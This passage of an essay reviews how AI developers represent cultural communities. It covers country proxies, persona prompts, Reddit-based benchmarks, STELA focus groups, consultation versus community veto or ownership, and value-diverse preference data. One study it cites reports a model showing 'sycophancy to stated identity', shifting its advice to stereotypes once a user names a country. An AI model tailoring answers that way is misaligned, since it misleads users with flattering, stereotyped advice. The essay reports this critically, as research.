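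Mistakes of this kind seem to be uncommon but serious. *"Mimics" of Injuries from Child Abuse* cites a study of 2,890 children who doctors suspected had been physically abused. Almost 5 percent had something else that looked like abuse, and about half of those had marks on the skin. Many of these cases were bone, blood or infectious diseases, so traditional treatments can explain only some of them. Even so, a family may face an investigation before anyone thinks of another explanation. *Guboow* (Lange-Herr, Rindlisbacher and colleagues, 2021) describes a boy of two and a half whose parents took him to a Swiss emergency department with fever and weight loss. Doctors saw marks on his abdomen and informed child protection, and forensic examiners then had to consider whether his symmetrical scars came from abuse or from a traditional treatment.

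A clinician uses knowledge of coining differently from how the nurse used her lesson about pain. Knowing about coining gives the clinician another possible explanation for marks that are already visible, and a question to ask. It does not require predicting what a Vietnamese patient believes or wants, and it helps even if only one family in fifty uses the treatment. Darsha and Cohen still advise checking for bleeding disorders, injury and abuse, whereas the nurse's lesson discouraged further checks. But knowledge of coining can also discourage checks if a doctor treats it as a trait list and explains away every bruise on a Vietnamese child as coining.

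Removing knowledge of groups from a language model would therefore be a poor response to the critics. A model needs such knowledge even to recognise a stereotype. In *Cultural (In)Competence*, Spliethöver, Lötfering and Bachmann (2026) tested how well models detect stereotypes in American, Dutch and Chinese contexts. The models did not reliably account for the context, and they reported stereotypes too often. Prompts in languages other than English seemed to help.

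### Communities as countries and survey scores

AI researchers most often describe a community by its country, because country is easy to record and large surveys already sort people by it. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) examines test sets built this way. Some contain statements that begin "In Chinese culture...", the same kind of sentence that Kleinman and Benson object to in medicine. The SeaExam test set puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label, and LLM-GLOBE treats the Arabic language as "Middle Eastern culture". Researchers are often aware of the problem. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) concedes that using country as a proxy flattens the diversity within it and "risks essentializing identity", but defends the choice as practical given the available data.

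Other researchers describe a country by its position on a few survey scales. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) gave eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1, a survey based on the dimensions of the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede. These dimensions score countries on qualities such as individualism. By default, most models' answers were closest to the United States' scores. When instructions named one of six countries, seven of the eight models moved closer to that country's scores, though they had trouble with Japan and China. This shows that models respond to a country's name. But a national score is an average, so a model could match China's perfectly while treating all 1.4 billion Chinese people as identical.

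A more detailed experiment suggests that something like this does happen. In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, Chuyao Wang (2026) took 685 respondents from each of 30 countries in the European Social Survey. Two small models, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-7B and Meta's Llama 3.1-8B, answered 42 survey questions in the role of each respondent. When Qwen was given only a respondent's age and sex, its average answers for the 30 countries were essentially uncorrelated with the real averages (median correlation −0.03). Adding the name of the country raised the correlation to 0.52. Adding education, politics, household and a dozen other details brought no consistent improvement, and information about income and work made the match worse.

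Qwen could hardly tell respondents from the same country apart. Within countries, the correlation between its answers and the real ones was about 0.03, while a simple statistical formula using five demographic facts reached 0.21. Chuyao Wang compares this to beliefs about national character. People from different places agree about what Germans or Italians are like, but their shared view does not match how Germans and Italians score on personality tests. A model may likewise have learned what people write about a country. The set-up caused part of the poor result, because the models ranked countries backwards on many questions until the prompt stated which end of the scale meant "agree". But clear labels raised the correlation within countries only to 0.08.

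Users may run into the same effect when they mention where they are from. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) examined how individualist or collectivist the answers of three models were, including Claude and Gemini. All three models' answers changed considerably when a country was named. One model followed the stated country whatever language the user wrote in, which the study calls "sycophancy to stated identity". A Japanese user who mentions Japan only to get the right tax rules might also get advice that assumes she defers to her parents.

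### Communities as personas

A persona prompt is the easiest way to adapt a model to a group. The developer tells the model to speak as a member, for example "a sixty-year-old Black woman", and relies on what the model has learned about such people. *Large language models that replace human participants* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024; journal version 2025) compared such personas with real people. The researchers recruited 3,200 participants and covered 16 American identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered questions about a group they belonged to, such as what it is like to be a woman in American society, while others answered as imagined members of a group that wasn't their own. In the summer of 2023, the researchers put the same questions to GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and two small open models, the 7B versions of Llama-2-Chat and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored.

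For some groups, the models' answers resembled an outsider's imitation more than a member's own answer. This was most consistent for non-binary people and people with impaired vision. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 said it could not see images of crowds at the border. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson attribute this to training text, which rarely identifies its author, so a phrase like "blind people" may well come from someone who is not blind. They support this explanation with the finding that a name such as Darnell Pierre usually produced answers closer to those of real Black men than the label "Black man" did. The models showed no such effect on narrower tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive.

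The models also understated the variety within every group. On nearly all measures, 100 answers from a model varied less than 100 answers from people. The two GPT models tended to use only three of five possible answer categories. Many of the models' non-binary personas complained that others ignored their pronouns, while one real participant explained that he used both "he" and "they". The researchers tried raising the temperature setting, which makes a model's choice of words more random, but GPT-4 began producing gibberish before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's.

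Prompting a model to answer as someone with a particular identity can also essentialise people in the way Tsai objects to. When GPT-4 was prompted to reply as a Black woman, it opened one response with "Hey girl!", and as a white man it opened one with "Hey buddy". Developers sometimes use identities only to get a wider range of answers, but randomly chosen personal details, such as owning a cat, widened the range at least as well on most of the models tested.

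Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B on American attitudes and on values in 63 countries. Political views explained about 1.5 percent of the variation ($\eta^2$) in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67 percent of the variation in a model's answers. In the two-group example above, these figures correspond to splits of 56 to 44 and 91 to 9. The larger models stereotyped at least as much as the smallest. None of the four predicted individuals' answers better than simply looking up the most common answer among people with the same demographics.

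This finding fits with flattening, though Chen and colleagues present the two as opposites. If a model makes the members of each group more alike, the group label explains a larger share of the remaining variation. When asked for percentages, the models also came close to the overall spread of American opinion, so a developer who checked only the national totals would have missed the error.

Some results conflict, however. In *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), replacing a persona's entire demographic identity changed a model's answers by less than 2 percent of their error, and attributes based on race had the weakest effect. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) reports that groups whose members disagree strongly in real life often produce very similar personas. The studies used different questions and prompts, which may explain some of the conflict. For now,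 a developer can't assume that a persona prompt will either exaggerate or ignore a group's identity, and has to test the model in question.

Adding detail to personas may not prevent stereotyping. Tervalon and Murray-García mention a patient who is Mexican American, a man, a father, a husband, a Catholic, a mechanic, a night-school student and a resident of East Los Angeles, and argue that only he can say how these combine. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026) found that when a persona combines even two features, models' answers tend to follow one and drop the other. This held for three ways of asking, and telling Claude Haiku 4.5 to consider both identities did not help. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) tested two methods of training models to play personas better, and both made the simulated population less varied.

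*Personas Are Not People* (2026) criticizes the practice of treating identity as a fixed attribute, because a real person behaves differently from one situation to the next. Bilingual adults, for example, rated pain differently in Spanish and English, and a longer list of attributes would not capture that difference.

### Communities as online forums

Researchers can describe a community from what its members write on forums, without guessing from demographic labels. Lin and Wei (2026), in *CommunityBench*, built a test from 6,919 communities on Reddit, a discussion site where users vote comments up or down. They assume that society consists of clusters whose members largely share values. If so, a model for each community could suit most of its members without the expense of a model for each person.

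The test has 12,149 items, each with a post and usually four real comments on it as candidate responses. The votes show which comments the community preferred. The model also receives a profile of the community, which Lin and Wei produced by having GPT-4o summarise the 50 most upvoted posts in each forum. In one version, GPT-4o had to write exactly three bullet points of at most 15 words, covering who the group believes it is, what it values, and how warm and competent it seems. This produces a list of traits based on posts the majority had already approved.

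The test covered seventeen models: three versions of Qwen2.5, three of Qwen3, three Llama models, two GLM-4 models, InternLM3, Mistral 7B, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Grok-4.

| Task | What the model does | Lowest result | Highest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference identification | Picks the comment the community liked most | 29.6% (Llama 3.1 8B) | 40.3% (DeepSeek-V3) |
| Preference distribution prediction | Estimates how the votes divide; the figure shows how often it gets the favourite right | 9.6% (DeepSeek-R1) | 34.5% (Grok-4) |
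| Community identification | Works out which community produced a given pattern of votes | 29.2% (DeepSeek-R1) | 84.3% (GPT-4o) |
| Community-consistent generation | Writes a reply in the community's manner; other models compare replies in pairs to produce a rating | −509 (InternLM3) | 812 (DeepSeek-R1) |

The best model picked the comment a community preferred 40 percent of the time, only 15 points better than guessing among four comments. Models scored much higher at identifying communities, but those scores are misleading. When Lin and Wei hid the votes, GPT-4o kept 92 percent of its accuracy, which means it mostly recognised communities from their topics and wording.

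DeepSeek-R1 was the best at writing in a community's style but among the worst at picking what the community liked. It scored 9.6 percent at picking, far below chance, possibly because the limit on answer length cut off its reasoning. Still, its results suggest that developers who judge a community's model by whether it sounds right could be misled.

The votes also bear on the premise that members agree. Lin and Wei measured disagreement as entropy, which is 0 when all the votes go to one comment and rises as they spread out:

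$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of votes for comment $i$. With four comments, the maximum is 2 bits, when each gets a quarter of the votes. The average was 1.54 bits. A community whose votes split 60, 20, 15 and 5 percent has about that much entropy, and 40 percent of its votes go to comments other than the favourite.

The figure can't settle whether the premise is true, though it appears to count against it. Lin and Wei chose four comments that differed in popularity and emotional tone, so they are not a fair sample of what members say to one another. They also had to estimate the votes, because Reddit publishes only the difference between votes for and against. Their method adds the same number of assumed votes to every comment on a post, which makes the shares more equal when there are few real votes. A member can also vote for all four comments, so a spread of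 votes doesn't necessarily mean that members disagree. The test assumes agreement within communities and does not establish it.

Lin and Wei also found that models did better with a community's actual conversations than with GPT-4o's summary of them, and worst with only the forum's basic details. This suggests that a summary loses information about what people prefer, as critics of trait lists would expect. Accuracy was also clearly lower for forums with few subscribers. Lin and Wei attribute this to having less data about them, though a small forum's recorded preferences are also less reliable because fewer people vote. A small people or congregation that writes little online would have both problems, and a general model is also least likely to serve such a community well.

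## Choosing who speaks for the community and what they can decide

REDD+, a United Nations programme to protect forests, requires local communities to take part in its planning. In Uganda, the organisations running the consultation sorted the population into smallholder farmers, bricklayers, charcoal dealers and timber traders, then invited "representatives" of each trade. Nobody in those trades had authorised the invitees to speak for them. In Nigeria, organisers picked villagers who seemed typical of rural people. Townsend and Lupin (2021), in *Representation and Epistemic Violence*, object that the organisers counted a few individuals' remarks as their community's answer.

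An AI developer can easily do the same by hiring twenty annotators from a country and labelling their choices the country's preferences. The developer has to decide whose account of the community to rely on, and also how much power those people will have over the model.

### Speaking as a member and speaking for the group

Someone who speaks for a group makes statements that count as the group's own and bind it, while someone who speaks as a member expresses a perspective that members tend to share. Townsend and Lupin give the example of a drug company's spokesperson who announces that a vaccine was 95 percent effective in a trial. The company has to defend that figure, whatever she believes. On the main philosophical account, for her statement to count as the company's, the company must intend to make it and authorise her to do so, and she must know what to say and that she has the authority.

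An annotator who picks one of two responses speaks at most as an individual member of the community. A thousand annotators' choices are good evidence of what members like, which may be enough to choose between two greetings. But none of those annotators has agreed to anything on the community's behalf. If a developer wants to train a model on recordings of ceremonies, a survey showing that 70 percent of members don't mind does not amount to the community's permission.

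Political theorists call a person who resembles a group its descriptive representative. The Nigerian organisers chose people for their resemblance to the community and then treated them as if they had authority. The theorist Hanna Pitkin held that representing people means acting in their interest and responding to them. A lawyer the village elected may do both even if she is not a typical villager, and a typical villager may do neither. *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) applies Pitkin's work to AI.

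An audience can also turn someone into a representative, which the philosopher Wendy Salkin calls "audience conferral". Her examples of informal representatives in *Speaking for Others* range from Martin Luther King Jr. to a neighbour at a city council meeting. The neighbour becomes her street's representative when the councillors treat her as one. Annotators can similarly become representatives when a developer treats them as speaking for a nation, though they may never learn of it.

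People who do notice often resent it. Townsend and Lupin cite interviews with Aboriginal civil servants in Australia. One of them, Jay, kept telling colleagues to ask Aboriginal people themselves, but they still took his opinions as the Indigenous view, so he learned to put on a "blank face". Another, Bob, suspected that his department asked its Aboriginal staff about a policy only so it could say it had consulted Aboriginal people. In *Refining the definitions of cultural safety, cultural competency and Indigenous health*, Curtis, Loring and colleagues (2025) call the extra cultural work that falls on minority staff and patients "cultural load", and ask health professionals to reduce it where it is unwanted and unpaid. An AI company that asks its few Māori employees to check a model's Māori answers on top of their jobs imposes the same load.

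In *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, Alcoff (1991) does not rule out speaking for people who are unlike oneself or less privileged, because silence can also harm those who have no platform of their own. She wants speakers to examine why they wish to speak, how their position affects what they say, whether they are answerable for it, and what their words do to the people concerned. Answerability is the important requirement for AI because a developer cannot stay silent. A general model answers questions from and about a community whether or not anyone has consulted that community.

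Another remedy is to "pass the mic" to members of the group. Jacobin's *Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò* (2022), an interview with the philosopher, objects that this gives disproportionate power to the elite of an oppressed group. The members who get to speak usually got there through education, money or connections that most of the group lacks. Cross and colleagues noticed something similar among minority professionals in the 1980s. An AI advisory board of graduates from a community may be better than a board with no members of it, but the developer still can't assume that the graduates want what their less educated relatives want.

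### What matching patients and clinicians achieves

Health services have tested how much resemblance alone achieves by matching patients with clinicians of the same ethnicity. *A Review of Reviews Assessing Patient–Provider Racial and Ethnic Concordance* (Jackson, Apilado and Koehlmoos, 2025) assessed ten reviews of this and related practices, mostly in mental health care, and the results are mixed. A large analysis from 2011 found that treatment outcomes hardly differed when clients had a therapist of their own ethnicity, although effects were larger for Black clients. An older analysis of ten studies found no significant difference for Black or white clients in how long they stayed in treatment or how well they functioned afterwards. Matching did seem to make young people from ethnic minorities less likely to drop out.

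The findings on communication with doctors also conflict. A 2018 review linked racial matching to better communication for Black patients on most measures. A 2024 review found that in most analyses the link disappeared once researchers accounted for other differences between patients. None of the ten reviews included a randomised trial, so patients with a matched clinician may already have differed from the others. Jackson and colleagues rated six of the reviews as low or critically low in quality.

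Jackson and colleagues connect the larger effects of matching for Black clients with research on mistrust of services. If that explanation is right, a matched therapist helps partly because the client is more willing to trust them. Annotators can't help in that way, because users never meet them. Matching annotators to users by ethnicity might still improve a model's training data, but the healthcare results are weak evidence that it would help much.

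### Five possible spokespeople

A **representative sample** gives everyone in a population a similar chance of taking part, so the loudest people don't dominate. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) used one to write objectives for a chatbot that deals with mental health and suicide. In two online dialogues, members of the American public submitted more than 1,000 statements about good outcomes, bad outcomes and limits on the chatbot's behavior. The researchers predicted how participants would have voted on statements they hadn't voted on, added these predictions to the real votes, and broke down the totals by age, religion, ethnicity and other traits. A group's apparent opinion could therefore rest partly on these predictions.

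National samples serve small communities worst. The usual margin of error for a share $p$ among $n$ people is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

In a survey of 1,000 people, the margin of error on an evenly divided question is about 3 percentage points either way. A community that makes up 1 percent of the population will have about ten members in the sample, and for them the margin is roughly 31 points. If five of the ten prefer an answer, the true share could be anywhere from about a fifth to four-fifths. Estimates for the community will therefore swing from one survey to the next, even though those for the majority are precise. Researchers can recruit extra members of the community, but they then need a rule for who belongs to it, and members may dispute that rule.

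**Delegates and organisations** can negotiate for a community, which a sample cannot do. A tribal council or a patients' association, for example, can commit its members to an agreement and complain when the developer breaks it. But an organisation may ignore members who have little standing in it, such as young people, dissenters and those who have moved away. Outsiders can also corrupt the choice of delegate. Townsend and Lupin cite complaints from Indigenous communities that consultants paid individuals to pose as spokespeople. A developer may discover the problem only when members reject a system that their supposed leaders approved.

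**Cultural experts**, such as linguists, elders or civil rights lawyers, can explain why an answer offends people, which a vote would not reveal, but they may know less about how ordinary members talk and live. In *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering*, Chang (2026) warns that evaluations of AI for Hakka, a minority language in Taiwan, may favour formally recognised experts, dominant varieties of the language and people with better access to technology. A model that passed such an evaluation might use a form of Hakka that scholars approve of but some villagers find unfamiliar.

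**Traces that people leave online**, such as Lin and Wei's Reddit votes, are plentiful and cheap to collect, and they record what people did when no researcher was asking. These traces leave out people who are offline, people who only read, and speakers of languages that are more often spoken than written. Chang points out that even a large collection of text may consist mostly of standard writing, official documents or one dialect. A model's average score for the language can then improve while the model continues to fail speakers of other varieties. The people who wrote the posts also did not agree to speak for anyone, and Chang adds that using a system does not give its owner permission to collect and reuse what one writes.

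**Simulated members** are model personas used in place of real participants. Agnew and colleagues reviewed sixteen proposals for using them, thirteen in research papers and three from companies selling the service. They found promises of greater speed or scale in fourteen proposals, lower costs in eight, and more demographic diversity in eight. One proposal gave a cost of about a thirtieth of what a standard online platform charges for human participants. Six included the argument that simulation spares people from harm, for example in experiments on what to say to someone who is suicidal.

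Some objections to simulated participants are practical: models portray minorities badly, as the persona experiments found, make things up, and reflect the attitudes of the period in which their training text was written. Agnew and colleagues accept that better models might overcome these problems. Their deeper objection would apply even to a model that predicted every member's answer correctly. Human participants can withhold data, opt out, voice discontent and resist, and simulating them takes those powers away. Similarly, a perfect opinion poll could predict who would win an election, but it would not entitle the government to cancel the vote.

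Agnew and colleagues also question whether researchers can know what an answer means when no person gave it. They imagine an alien that appears in a laboratory and nudges the mouse, which registers a rating for a website. The researcher can't count this as a preference, because she has no grounds for thinking that the movement meant to the alien what a click means to her. Someone who wants only accurate predictions may not find this persuasive, since predictions can be useful without that understanding. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) takes a middle position: simulations can complement human participants but cannot replace them. Using a simulated panel to find confusing questions before a survey would fit that position, but using one to approve a release would not, and the failure would be hard to notice because a simulated panel would not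 complain afterward.

### STELA, an early attempt with four communities

Between December 2022 and March 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind asked members of four American communities how a chatbot should behave. *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) describes eight online focus groups with 44 people: 12 women, 9 Latina/o/x participants, 11 African Americans and 12 Southeast Asians. Each person received $150 for about two hours.

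Before the groups met, experts on hate speech and discrimination listed harmful things that people say online about each community. The researchers used a language model to generate conversations on these themes and selected six to ten for each session. They left out conversations that were plainly harmless or very toxic, because they wanted cases that people would disagree about. Participants rated each chatbot reply from "not appropriate" to "fully appropriate", discussed it with a moderator, and rated it again. In one conversation, a user from rural Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship, and the chatbot says he is ineligible because he has worked for five years as a software engineer. A participant thought the chatbot should have said it couldn't tell whether he was eligible and referred him to someone who could.

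The researchers then turned such comments into rules. For example, when a participant said a reply "came off as judgmental and mean", the researchers wrote a rule that the chatbot should not be rude or judgemental towards the user. They merged similar rules from different groups, and experts checked that the wording was faithful to what participants had said. The final set had 38 rules.

Bergman and colleagues compared the community rules with the published rules for three models: Anthropic's Claude, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. They sorted all the rules into ten categories, sometimes placing one rule in several. Impartiality accounted for 21 percent of the placements in the community rules, 4 percent in Sparrow's and none in the other two. Preventing harm accounted for 11 percent in the community rules and between 31 and 73 percent in the developers'. The communities also wanted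 more factual support and less certainty on complicated social questions. Unlike the developers' rules, the community rules didn't cover human rights or long-term risks from AI.

The comparison is weaker evidence of the communities' priorities than it might seem. Participants who see no openly toxic replies have less reason to ask for rules against them, and people discussing stereotypes may not think to mention privacy. *CALMA* (2025) similarly points out that STELA derived its rules from conversations that researchers chose, on themes set in advance. Participants in each community's first session could name missing themes, which the researchers used in the second session, but they did not choose the overall subject.

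Everyone also had to speak fluent English, and "Southeast Asian" covers people with roots in many countries. Bergman and colleagues merged the rules into one set for all four communities, though they kept a few requests from single groups, such as the Latina/o/x participants' objection to the term "illegal aliens". They acknowledge that the process was not fully participatory, since participants did not talk to the chatbot, propose rules themselves or control the results. The study also did not test whether a model that followed the 38 rules would serve these communities better.

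### New Zealand's move from competence to safety

New Zealand's medical regulator, the Medical Council, tried to give patients and communities more authority over what counts as good care. It had required cultural competence since at least 2006, when it issued a statement on the subject. Curtis and colleagues reviewed 59 articles, consulted Māori doctors through their professional association, and recommended cultural safety instead. They were addressing a serious disparity, with life expectancy for Māori 7.3 years shorter than for other New Zealanders in 2010–2012.

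Their 2019 definition applies Ramsden's idea to organisations as well as clinicians, and requires both to hold themselves accountable for culturally safe care "as defined by the patient and their communities". In October 2019 the Medical Council replaced its statement on cultural competence with one on cultural safety. Other regulators and government agencies in New Zealand and Australia also adopted the definition.

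Six years later, Curtis and colleagues were disappointed with much of what followed. Organisations said they were committed to cultural safety, but their understanding of it was often superficial or confused, and most courses with that name still taught something closer to cultural competence. Institutions mostly treated cultural safety as a duty of individual staff and took on little responsibility themselves. Assessments remained weak and relied heavily on professionals' self-reflection. This verdict is based on the experience of seven experts, not a survey, but those experts wrote the definition and had good reason to hope it had worked.

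They also regretted that regulators had dropped cultural competence, since they had never intended that to happen. Their 2025 proposal keeps cultural competence and cultural safety as separate ideas. Competence involves recognising different beliefs and knowing how to act on them, while safety involves examining who has power and how it affects care. A clinician who has thought hard about her own prejudice still needs to know what coining is. Similarly, a model can produce respectful questions and still give bad advice because it has no information about a patient's medicines.

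Developers could easily repeat the institutional mistake by instructing a model to be humble about culture while choosing annotators, tests and release dates exactly as before. This would leave cultural safety to the model. New Zealand's experience suggests that developers would adopt the new vocabulary faster than they would change who makes decisions.

The 2025 revision explicitly calls for transferring some power to patients and communities so that they can comment on how safe their care is. A right to comment is fairly weak, because the hospital can listen and change nothing. Curtis and colleagues conclude that cultural safety is politically vulnerable, citing a 2024 circular in which the government told agencies to provide services according to "need not race". A community whose influence depends on an institution's goodwill can lose that influence when the institution's leaders change.

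### Being consulted, holding a veto and owning the model

A community that is consulted can give advice, which the developer may ignore. A community with a veto can block decisions such as releasing a model. If it owns the data or the model, it can also decide what happens instead. These powers lead to different results at each stage of a project.

| Decision | With consultation | With a veto | With ownership of data and model |
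|---|---|---|---|
| What to collect | Members advise, and the developer chooses | Members can refuse a collection | Members plan the collection and set its terms |
| What counts as a good answer | Members comment on the developer's test | Members can reject the test | Members write the test |
| Whether to release | The developer hears objections and decides | The developer needs consent | Members decide who may use the model |
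| An update that undoes agreed behaviour | Members can complain | Members can block it, if the veto covers updates | Members can keep the old version |

Co-production means designing, delivering and evaluating something with community members as equal partners. This gives them more say than consultation does, but not necessarily ownership. It is rare in healthcare training. In *Cultural competency and inclusion training for healthcare professionals*, Beeston, Chitrakar and colleagues (2026) examined 21 published programmes for working health professionals and found only one that was fully co-produced. LGBTQ+ community members helped design, deliver and evaluate that programme, which used five storytelling events. Some other programmes used community facilitators or panels of experts. Participants liked hearing from people with lived experience, but Beeston and colleagues consider the evidence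 limited, and a course that participants like doesn't necessarily improve care.

A hepatitis B course in Australia's Northern Territory gives a better idea of the work involved. About 6 percent of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people there have the chronic infection, compared with less than 1 percent of Australians overall. Doctors and nurses could take courses on it, but Aboriginal health workers had none of their own. *The most culturally safe training I've ever had* (Hosking, De Santis and colleagues, 2023) describes how a team of Indigenous and non-Indigenous people made one. Aboriginal health practitioners first trained in hepatitis B and in teaching. They then joined workshops to develop the lessons, role plays, games and evaluation tools, starting from the structure of the national course for doctors and nurses.

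Two of the non-Indigenous researchers took a draft to a very remote community and went through it with George Garambaka Gurruwiwi, a senior community worker whose first language is Yolŋu Matha. The team changed the material, then checked that they had understood his comments. Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander facilitators taught much of the course, and the 26 people who attended the pilots rated it highly. The team also found that people could learn comfortably only if the organisers took care of food, money, cultural obligations, and rules about gender and kinship. Such rules can also affect who feels able to speak at an AI workshop. The project still relied on few people. The territory has over 100 Indigenous languages and dialects, and Gurruwiwi was at first the only man on the team.

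In AI, communities have gained some influence over evaluation. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) presents Samiksha, a method for testing health chatbots in which community members and specialists create the categories and judgements together. Members therefore help decide what counts as a good answer, whereas earlier tests often relied on experts or crowds of paid workers. However, developers can still release a chatbot that fails a test members helped to write.

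Chang's proposal for Hakka goes further. It would give a community enforceable rights to authorise data collection, set acceptable uses, correct errors and decide whether anyone may reuse the data or the model's output. Chang predicts that, among systems with similar data and models, those that give a community real authority over evaluation and correction will find and fix more culturally important errors. This is still a hypothesis, because the proposal is purely conceptual and reports no data. Researchers could test it by building two versions of a Hakka assistant and giving speakers correction rights over only one.

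Data sovereignty is the idea that a people should govern the data about itself and its language. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, has put this into practice by gathering recordings from speakers of Māori, building its own speech recognition, and keeping the recordings under a licence that restricts how outsiders use them. Few communities have a broadcaster with engineers, so many would have to adapt a large company's model and might own their recordings but not the model trained on them. They could refuse to license the recordings again, but removing what a model has already learned is hard, and once a developer publishes a model for download, nobody can recall every copy. A community therefore needs to agree terms for release, updates and reuse before it hands over any data.

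Choosing the right spokesperson matters more when a community has stronger rights. A religious council with a veto over a health chatbot could block accurate answers about contraception that many members want. Táíwò's worry about elites applies more strongly to such a council than to one that only gives advice. Chang stresses that communities have competing interests and wants less represented speakers to share in the decisions. One safeguard would be to let a council control the community's version of the model while leaving each member free to use the general one.

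### Whether consultation is only for show

Critics say that consulting people without giving them power lets a developer look inclusive while changing nothing. Agnew and colleagues warn that shallow participation produces a "veneer" of inclusion. They build on the planning theorist Sherry Arnstein, who argued that genuine participation has to redistribute power to people who lack it. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) identifies 26 organisations whose guidance encourages developers to involve affected people in order to redistribute agency over how AI is designed, but it also reports gaps between such guidance and current practice.

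OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme funded ten experiments in public participation. According to the summaries in *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale* (Ganguly and Moats, 2024), most tested ways of gathering or condensing opinions, such as small video discussions, moderated focus groups and software that clusters similar statements. Ubuntu-AI, from the University of Michigan, instead developed a way to return value to creators whose work trains AI. Better tools for collecting opinions may help a company understand people, but they don't allow anyone to overrule it. The same is true of Anthropic's use of public votes to draft principles for a model.

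Developers have a serious reply, stated in *STELA*, that people's preferences are not always ethical and that a community's rules may conflict with human rights or the law. Some of these tensions appeared when Bergman and colleagues had outside experts review the 38 rules against safety practice, legal standards and human rights. They conclude that deferring to experts is less participatory but may sometimes be necessary. One reason they chose the conversations themselves was to protect participants, who would otherwise have had to read abuse aimed at people like them. Two of the *STELA* researchers, Stevie Bergman and Shakir Mohamed, also co-wrote the critique of simulated participants, so the dispute is not simply between companies and outside critics.

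The reply justifies limits on what a community may decide, but not leaving every remaining decision to the developer. The developer could publish the limits in advance, for instance that no community rule may endanger a patient or deny someone accurate medical information, and then be bound by the community's choices within them. It could also let an independent body settle disputes about where the limits lie, since the developer has commercial reasons to draw them in its own favour.

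Outsiders can check whether a community's participation has any effect. Instead of counting consultation meetings, Chang suggests looking at who holds decision rights, how corrections work, and whether accepted corrections change what the system does. Suppose Hakka speakers submit 40 corrections and the developer accepts 30. If the model still makes 25 of those 30 mistakes a year later, the speakers have had very little power.

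## Collecting preferences and handling disagreement within the community

Even people with real authority over a model can express only the preferences that the developer's questions allow. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this fault in the usual way of collecting preference data with a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". One community member may want a reply that draws on religious faith, and another may want one that leaves religion out. If the developer shows both of them four secular replies, it will record a favourite from each but learn nothing about that difference.

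The answer format can also hide mixed judgements. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate replies to gender-related prompts on five qualities. About a fifth of the replies rated emotionally aware were also rated toxic. Asking people only to pick a favourite would have missed this overlap. The researchers then fine-tuned small models on the toxicity ratings. Using the full five-point scale reduced toxic output about 22 percent more than using only "agree" and "disagree". But the two-point version left out neutral ratings, so the models trained on it also had less data to learn from.

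### A survey of 15,000 people and 21 models

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, released their study in 2025 and revised it in February 2026. They began with about 200 people in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants who disliked all the replies offered could describe a better one, and they also wrote their own replies to four prompts.

Two dimensions of values stood out in what people wanted. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel had derived both from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values (such as religion, family ties and respect for authority) to secular-rational values (such as reason and individual choice). The other runs from survival values (which put economic and physical security first) to self-expression values (such as tolerance, environmental protection and a say in decisions).

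The main survey had nationally representative samples of 3,000 people per country. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for a wedding toast or for tips on public speaking. Every prompt came with four replies: one for each end of a value dimension, one balanced between them, and the default reply of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Choosing the secular-rational or self-expression reply scored 1, the balanced reply 0.5, and the traditional or survival reply 0. A person's position on each dimension was the average of these scores.

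People within each country differed widely. Most scored near the middle, but every country had substantial numbers of people with each of the four combinations of values. The countries differed little from one another, perhaps because the prompts were everyday requests rather than questions about God or abortion. A developer who sorted these users by country would have learned little about which replies they wanted.

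Zhang and colleagues gave the same prompts to 21 models, and GPT-4o judged whether each reply leaned to either side of a balanced reply. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. Only 41 percent of participants scored at least as high as the lowest model score on each of the two dimensions. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

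The 41 percent figure may exaggerate the mismatch. The main analysis leaves out every case where someone picked the default Llama reply, which people did 61 percent of the time in the United States, 53 percent in Italy, 51 percent in France, 45 percent in Brazil and 35 percent in India. Zhang and colleagues excluded these choices because the default usually leaned the same way as one of the other replies, which gave that side two chances to be picked. The reason is fair, but the exclusion also removes much of the evidence that people like what models ordinarily write. When the researchers included these choices, preferences shifted towards self-expression, though many people in every country still leaned towards survival values. Opinion remained balanced between traditional and secular-rational replies. The models also date from spring 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may lean differently.

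### Why four replies can amount to one

Developers usually produce candidate responses by giving a model the same prompt several times and relying on the temperature setting for variety, but this varies the wording much more than the substance. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the message "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" four times, every reply began "Of course!" and asked some version of what was on the user's mind. Raising the temperature did not reliably widen the range of values in the replies.

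Probability explains part of the problem. If a model gives a traditional reply with probability $p$ each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one traditional reply among four is

$$1-(1-p)^4$$

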